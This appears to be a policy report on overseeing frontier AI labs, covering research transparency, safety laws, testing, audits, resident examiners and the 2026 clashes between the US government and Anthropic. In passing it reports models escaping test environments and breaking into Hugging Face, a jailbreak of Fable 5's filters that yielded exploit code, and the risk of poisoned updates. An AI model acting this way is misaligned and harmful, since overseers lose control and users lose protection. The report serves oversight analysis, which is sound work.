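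An AI company's chips and customers are its equivalent of the mine. The company with the most of both can use a published method on the largest scale. Plan A would also let companies keep some large datasets private, so they might compete over data instead of methods. Publication should weaken the incentive to race, but the AI Futures Project goes too far when it says the incentive would evaporate.

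This matters more for a country hoping that openness alone will end the race than under an agreement that also limits the pace of development directly. Under such an agreement, openness only has to make cheating less tempting.

The AI Futures Project also points out that a company required to publish every result may stop looking for bad news. If a test might show its model lying to users, the company has an incentive to protect its reputation by not running the test. Private auditing weakens that incentive because only the auditors and perhaps some rivals would see the result. Plan A partly addresses this, since anyone who suspects a problem could buy compute and run the test. But they would have to think of the test themselves, and they would know the model less well than its developers do.

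### What nobody can take back

Open publication can't be reversed once people have read the research, whereas a government can relax a secrecy rule after a year. One critic concludes that governments should prefer plans they can change later, because the right policy is so uncertain, and that total research transparency is not such a plan.

Kokotajlo wants progress under Plan A to be reversible. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the world would build many more chips during a long slowdown, so a restarted race would go much faster than the one the agreement had stopped. The plan would therefore have governments destroy the newer data centres if the agreement collapsed. But they could not destroy ten years of published methods. Each country would restart the race with its old chips and much better ideas for using them, and its competitors would have the same ideas, which would create the close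 race Bostrom feared.

Governments could reduce this risk by opening up slowly. The safety quota, which starts at about 5% of compute, would let them see how much useful capabilities research leaks out before opening up further. They could also stop publishing if relations got worse, and what rivals had already learned would gradually lose its value as methods improved. But an agreement that slowed research would keep old methods useful for longer.

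### Trade secrets and the American lead

Total research transparency would wipe out intellectual property that AI companies have spent billions of dollars creating, and governments might owe them compensation. Cotra, who supports the idea, says on Planned Obsolescence that it would mean strong-arming the world's most powerful companies, and she expects a more limited system built on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%, and expects both the leading labs and much of the American executive branch to dislike the transparency rules.

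Companies that have fallen behind have more to gain, because they would get the leaders' methods for free. Customers could then choose among more products of similar quality. The AI Futures Project sees this as one of the main attractions of compulsory open research, since one company would find it harder to pull far ahead.

Compulsory publication would also make the United States give up part of its lead over China. Supporters have a good reply when publication is part of an agreement, because the United States would get inspections and a limit on Chinese development in return. They also doubt that the secrets are safe now. Lifland and colleagues note that American labs are far from being able to keep out a determined state. If China will steal a method anyway, publishing it does the United States little harm and lets everyone else study it.

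But theft takes effort and produces an incomplete picture, and a spy may not know which of a thousand experiments mattered, whereas publication delivers everything at once, with documentation. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for acting alone depends on how much Chinese companies would otherwise steal, and they leave that question open. The United States would also keep its advantage in chips under a purely domestic rule, while Plan A would limit that advantage too.

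### Punishing publication instead

Plan A controls large computers but lets ideas circulate. The critic who wanted advanced methods restricted to researchers with security clearances fears that someone could then publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and inspecting giant data centres would no longer help. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that progress depends on people who experiment with small models and publish what they find. He expects that once they discover the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to build superintelligence.

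The critic therefore regards criminal penalties for passing on advanced methods as only a minimum, and would prefer a law that dissolved the labs and forbade anyone to found a new one, fund AI research or train as a researcher. The critic estimates a 98% chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of control if the labs continue as they are, and if that estimate is right, almost any delay would justify the sacrifices it required.

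The field's history supports part of this argument. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If Google had kept it secret, AI would probably have developed more slowly. Much of the progress so far came from research that companies published, although the AI Futures Project says that companies race because they can profit from secrets.

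The critic also doubts that better public information would help. People have had warnings about AI for 20 years, and the critic thinks more research to read would not persuade those who remain unconvinced by what they can already see. METR's experience suggests otherwise, at least for experts, who raised new points as soon as they could see the evidence. We can infer little from it about whether voters would respond the same way.

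Kokotajlo warned that the public would find the risks harder to judge under such restrictions, but granted that they would have some benefits. He said restrictions on speech are generally bad for the usual reasons, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to adopt them and someone found a way to reduce the harm. He also thinks that a complete halt to large-scale AI research, an alternative that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

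Another difficulty with the criminal approach, which its supporter concedes, is that other governments would have more reason to fund their own research if the United States stopped American research from reaching them. The restrictions would therefore have to be international, and they would be harder to check than limits on chips, because inspectors can count computers but can't easily detect two researchers sharing a method in conversation.

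Which approach is safer depends largely on whether a small team can find a much more efficient method without large experiments. If it can, full transparency would spread the method before regulators could react, and even strict secrecy might fail once a second team found it independently. If the important discoveries need enormous compute, inspectors can control the experiments themselves, and criminal penalties to enforce secrecy would mainly stop outsiders from checking the work.

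## How much access to AI research could governments require?

Governments could require labs to show officials their research without publishing it. A company would keep more of its secrets from rivals than under total research transparency, and someone outside the company could still judge whether a model was safe. The value of this access depends mostly on how early officials see the research and whether they can act on it.

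Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so federal officials still depend largely on the companies' consent for access.

| Measure | What officials see | Law in December 2026 |
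|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | What a company writes about its own precautions | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Certain failures, after the company notices them | California and the EU; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Testing before release | The model, for a few weeks | Voluntary in the United States and Britain; the EU can test models on its market |
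| Audits | Internal records, through an outside auditor | Illinois from 2028 |
| Resident examiners | Daily work inside the lab | None |
| Power to halt | Whatever the other measures reveal | The EU, for models on its market |

### Safety frameworks

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. They must also send California's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries, which matter because labs use their newest models for research before releasing them.

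The RAISE Act also covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so companies would probably worry more about damage to their reputations.

These laws let companies decide most of what goes into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, lists features they share, such as thresholds at which a model's abilities would require new safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a state can punish a company for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones.

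In June Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter federal version. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than its public ones. Readers of the public version of the report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. That standard would be hard to meet, given how much METR had to leave out of its own report on the labs, and only someone with full access could confirm that a company had met it.

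### Incident reports

California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to fully understand how its models had been getting out of their test environment, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. Officials would have learned more from better monitoring inside the company.

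Under SB 53, a company must report the theft of model weights as an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's proposal drops that condition, which makes sense because a stolen model may do harm much later and in another country.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes requiring reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models". Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. A law with that wording might not have covered the break-in, which was the most serious incident of the year. A useful rule would also have to cover models still in training or testing.

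### Testing before release

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results. It did not require models to pass any test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct.

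Seventeen months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Under this order, number 14409, security agencies develop a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to a first group of trusted partners. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Trump cancelled a signing event in May, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

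Biden's order required companies to share information but did not set up government testing before release. Trump's order provides for testing, but companies can refuse. Refusing may be difficult in practice, since other companies will have seen that Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June after the White House imposed export controls.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

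OpenAI proposes compulsory testing for the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement, would examine each one before release and recommend changes. CAISI could not block a release, but the company would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

The proposal also sets a deadline for CAISI's testing. If CAISI missed it, for instance because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Critics could object that the public would then get untested models exactly when the testers were overwhelmed. Congress could also effectively end compulsory testing by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the requirement.

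OpenAI also has a reasonable worry, since an agency with no deadline could keep a product off the market by doing nothing. Congress could address both problems by letting CAISI extend the deadline if early results were alarming or the company had been slow to hand over the model.

A more basic problem, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), is that many of the tests OpenAI's plan relies on do not exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Building them will take years. If the deadlines took effect before the tests were ready, companies could meet every requirement without anyone learning much about their models.

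The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would give the government much more access. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

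The EU already has some of these powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, if they are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can ask for the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that refuse, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

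But the EU does not require approval before release, and the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would mostly avoid the act's requirements.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models only with the developers' agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of a legal right to access models. AISI is not asking for new obligations. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to help the industry develop standards, though it also notes that risks now appear earlier, during development.

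The main weakness of any test tied to release is that a model can speed up AI research, or break out of a sandbox, months before the public can use it. OpenAI's plan partly allows for this by adding regular assessments of the most advanced developers, whether or not they are about to release anything. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan also calls for continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

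### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be annual from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI supports a similar national rule, under which auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its internal controls work. A company with a weak framework could easily pass.

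Under Anthropic's proposal, an outside evaluator would read a developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions about risk. The evaluator could criticise the developer freely as long as it protected confidential details, such as a model's design. But the developer would only have to give "reasonable responses to relevant questions", so the evaluator would need to know what to ask.

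Companies would also have a reason to hire the least demanding evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, at least when the stakes are high. The industry could pay evaluators through a common fund, so that none of them depended on pleasing a single customer.

The White House has pushed for audits without requiring them by law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed an accord. It calls for controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding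 and said the companies should police themselves.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies can probably find auditors by then, but the auditors still have no established standard to apply, so the audits will depend heavily on which firms the companies choose.

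### Examiners inside the lab

Unlike a visiting auditor, a resident examiner works in the lab and can watch staff make decisions. Anthropic is already trying a voluntary version. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

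Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November, and proposes legally requiring every frontier company to provide such access.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal that circulated in November, would instead give federal examiners full access to buildings and models. The examiners would review safeguards while a model was still being built. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or arguments about what chatbots may say.

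Under this plan, scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would first agree on a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for microbes. The proposal also cites the Pentagon's existing practice of keeping inspectors inside its weapons contractors' factories.

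### How resident examination works elsewhere

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without an escort, and they compare what they find with the plant's licence, which sets detailed limits on how it may run. They cannot own shares in the company, and they move to another site after about seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. If they find something dangerous, they tell the commission, which can order the plant to shut down.

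At the largest banks, teams of federal examiners read internal reports, question staff and write confidential lists of problems the bank has to fix. If the bank doesn't fix them, the examiners' agency can issue a formal order. Senior examiners generally have to wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they supervised.

Neither system catches everything. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on one set of trades, although dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left data about those trades out of its reports to the examiners. An AI company could likewise leave an embarrassing experiment out of its reports, unless examiners could search its systems themselves.

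Regulators can also see a problem and fail to act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

The nuclear commission made a similar mistake at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

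### Would it work in an AI lab?

The government would need only 120 examiners to place twenty at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. But people who understand frontier research would be hard to recruit on a government salary, because the labs pay far more. OpenAI suggests letting CAISI hire quickly and pay competitively, and bringing in researchers for temporary government service. However, researchers who expect to return to a lab in two years may be reluctant to antagonize it.

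Examiners would also need help reading the evidence, because the labs' AI systems produce far more code and text than 20 people could read. OpenAI suggests that assessors also use AI. But if they used a model from the company they were examining, they would be relying on that company's product to find its faults.

Nuclear inspectors work from a detailed licence, but an AI examiner today would have little more than the company's own framework. That is why the November proposal starts with hazard levels. Six months is very little time to agree on those levels when the necessary tests may take years. Examiners could still be useful before the levels are agreed, because they could open files and follow up on anything odd.

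Evaluators would also learn a lab's most valuable algorithmic secrets. Anthropic wants them to keep any model they can access as secure as its sensitivity requires, and to promise not to copy or disclose confidential information, but they would still remember the methods.

Rotating examiners between companies protects against their growing too close to the companies they oversee, which is a concern for regulators of banks and power plants. But an examiner who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would arrive knowing a competitor's methods. The government could instead assign examiners to other work for a while, which would require hiring more people, and bar them from joining a lab immediately after leaving government.

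The proposal does not explain what happens when an examiner and a company disagree. It describes the examiner as a referee who will identify and address risks, but gives the examiner no power to stop a training run or a release. The penalties it lists are for companies that hide serious risks or ignore warnings in military and intelligence work. A company that did neither could go ahead with a training run or release even after a damning report from its examiners.

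### Who could stop a model?

The EU has the clearest legal power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article applies to models on the European market, so it would not by itself stop a training run in California.

Anthropic's June framework described several ways an American agency could block unsafe models. The agency might fine a company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixes a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could allow the agency to act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Congress could also require the agency to go to court, with a temporary ban available in an emergency.

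Those penalties concerned models that companies release. Amodei's November plan would also let the government block internal training and use, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The government would do this through a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. These powers matter most for automated AI research, where a dangerous model could help build its successor without being released.

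Amodei wants developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days suggested for the law. Outsiders cannot tell from a finished model whether its developer waited, but examiners with access to the company's computer logs could. Without such examiners, this kind of limit would be very hard to enforce.

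OpenAI's June plan would leave the final decision on releasing a model with developers. OpenAI argues that elected governments should decide how society manages the risks, but under the plan's testing rules the government could only advise a company not to release a dangerous model. Publishing that advice would put pressure on the company, especially if federal agencies also refused, as OpenAI suggests, to buy models that had not been through a recognised evaluation. Even so, a company determined to beat a rival could release the model.

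### What Congress might pass

In September 2026 senators were discussing a rule that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By early December there were three stronger proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER acts. Hashim and colleagues say that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

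MONITOR would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does in practice. Under a law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and have a clearer way to challenge a refusal.

Companies and advocacy groups disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that it must, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. OpenAI also wants one national standard for frontier safety. Anthropic would accept one only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own strictest proposals. A coalition asks Congress, in a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, to set a minimum and let states go further. The three December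 proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto any regulation Congress passed, and that enough Republicans might vote to override the veto but probably wouldn't. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans had seen in the midterm elections how unhappy voters were about AI.

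## What has happened when governments treated AI labs as security threats?

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, each time over a different concern. In February and March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its model Claude. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut the models off for everyone for 18 days.

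### Three meanings of "threat"

When people call an AI lab a security threat, they may mean that spies want to steal from it, that its product is dangerous, or that the company is disloyal or reckless. Each of these concerns calls for different measures.

| The worry | Who would do the harm | Measures that follow |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is a target for spies | Foreign agents, thieves, bribed staff | Stronger security, vetting, warnings from intelligence agencies |
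| The product is dangerous | Users, or the model itself | Testing, filters, limits on who may use it, withdrawal |
| The company is disloyal or reckless | Its owners and managers | Loss of government contracts, outside examiners, nationalisation |

A measure meant to reduce one of these dangers can make another worse. A lab targeted by spies needs the government's help, including secret information about who the spies are. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a centre where agencies and labs would share intelligence about people trying to misuse AI, starting with biological weapons. Hersman thinks the government's handling of Anthropic in June has left little of the trust such a centre would need.

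### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the Pentagon case, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only these written terms to rely on, because it could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor block it.

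In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on military use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

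On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

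Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off access the same day.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, its head of research, produced on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

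### Laws meant for saboteurs

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, because lawmakers worried in 2010 that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage or spy on them. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

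The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows similar exclusions under section 4713. Lawfare, a site on national security law, identified only one earlier public use of either law.

Michael's memo said that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this. Once Anthropic hands over a model, the company cannot access, change or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. The government then dropped that argument and said that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

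A poisoned update is possible, since nobody can yet tell from a model's weights everything it will do. But the government conceded that Claude posed no more of this risk than any other company's model. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it, and the memo did not explain why testing would be inadequate. The case against Anthropic therefore depended on its intentions, and the main evidence about those was its public dispute with the Pentagon, which a company planning secret sabotage would have had little reason to start.

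### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

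The strongest evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that the contract dispute alone would have led to the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports this, because it demanded new contract terms, not silence. But the same restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one in government had recorded a supply-chain concern. And a disagreement over terms is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but not a reason to forbid thousands of contractors to deal with the company.

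Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before being punished, that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. The law requires the secretary to find that no milder measure would work, and the record did not show that anyone had considered one. Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

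Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, criticised the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier keeps a say over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but a weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur.

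### The appeal

Anthropic filed a separate challenge to the designation under the 2018 law, because such cases go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

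At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. He said it hardly mattered whether the current model was safe, because the military would need a completely different one within three months. His point is the best argument for the designation, because the Pentagon depends on a supplier's future decisions as well as on the model it has already tested.

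On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges. It lists one brief supporting the government, from Thayer.

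The two courts disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's judgement, but they ruled on different actions.

| Government action | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation (California) |
| Hegseth's announcement | Told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Unlawful; no authority for a boycott (California) |
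| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Unlawful (California) |
| Designation under section 4713 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Lawful (Washington, 2–1) |

The government had made the same distinction after losing in California, telling the Washington court that these were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business, which was worth much more. The company had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

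On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant it. Morse bases this forecast on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

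### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safety filters.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, and the government acted within about a day, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

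The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned both models off for everyone worldwide because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

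Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies when a foreigner types a question to a model that stays on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that it had no authority to issue the order.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing they did not already have. However, the results come from the company with the most to gain from them, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims either.

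On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, along with staff and compute for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

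### What the shutdown cost users

Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, so most of them were left with a weaker model rather than none. Businesses had a harder time, because many had built Fable 5 into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that might send requests to Fable 5, work out which of their staff were foreign, and check their promises to customers before switching to another model. Legal and engineering teams had to do this without knowing how long the order would last.

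Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, so a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks removed a tool used to defend against them. After Fable 5 came back, the new filter wrongly blocked more ordinary programming requests than before.

Rasser says the government had only blunt tools, and wants Congress to create an agency that could review a suspected danger and choose a proportionate response. It might, for example, give a company a week to fix a filter and order the model withdrawn only if the company failed to do so. Rasser expects critics to say companies would capture such an agency, but argues that companies already have too much influence when one company's unchecked claims can shut down another's product. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models, which shows why someone neutral should test such claims.

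### Fast action, but no safer research

Both cases show that the American government can move against a single AI company within days, without a new law, a treaty or a secure campus. That speed would be useful if a lab were about to release something dangerous. It also lets officials act before anyone has checked the facts, and courts are much slower to correct any mistakes. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures after about a month, but her final ruling took six months.

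Neither action required Anthropic to do its research more safely. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what Claude could do. It did not ask for better protection of the model's weights, tests of whether the model would obey its operators, or slower development. The June order restricted who could use two finished models, but Anthropic could keep training their successors. The new filter and the promised testing were improvements, but they came out of negotiations and mostly apply just before a model reaches users.

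The June order's ban on foreign customers would also not have prevented some of the year's worst incidents, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Examiners working inside a lab would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, because they could have seen the early signs in May.

Officials also sent mixed signals about how dangerous they thought Anthropic was. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using an earlier version of Mythos. Lin took this as further evidence that the government did not fear sabotage. Another explanation is that agencies disagreed with each other. Either way, a company cannot tell what it should change from such signals.

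### Calls to nationalise the labs

Some people think these measures do not go far enough. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the owners of AI companies hold a "weapon of mass destruction" and that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. He would pay the owners nothing, unlike France, which compensated shareholders generously when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He sees this as a question of who rules the country, and wants the American left to get used to the idea of taking industries away from their owners.

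The argument relies partly on warnings from the labs' own staff. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and asks why anyone who believes that would keep building it. This is a fair question for the labs, but Ackerman also says outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. If so, the government should first send in inspectors who can find out, since that would require much less power than confiscating a lab.

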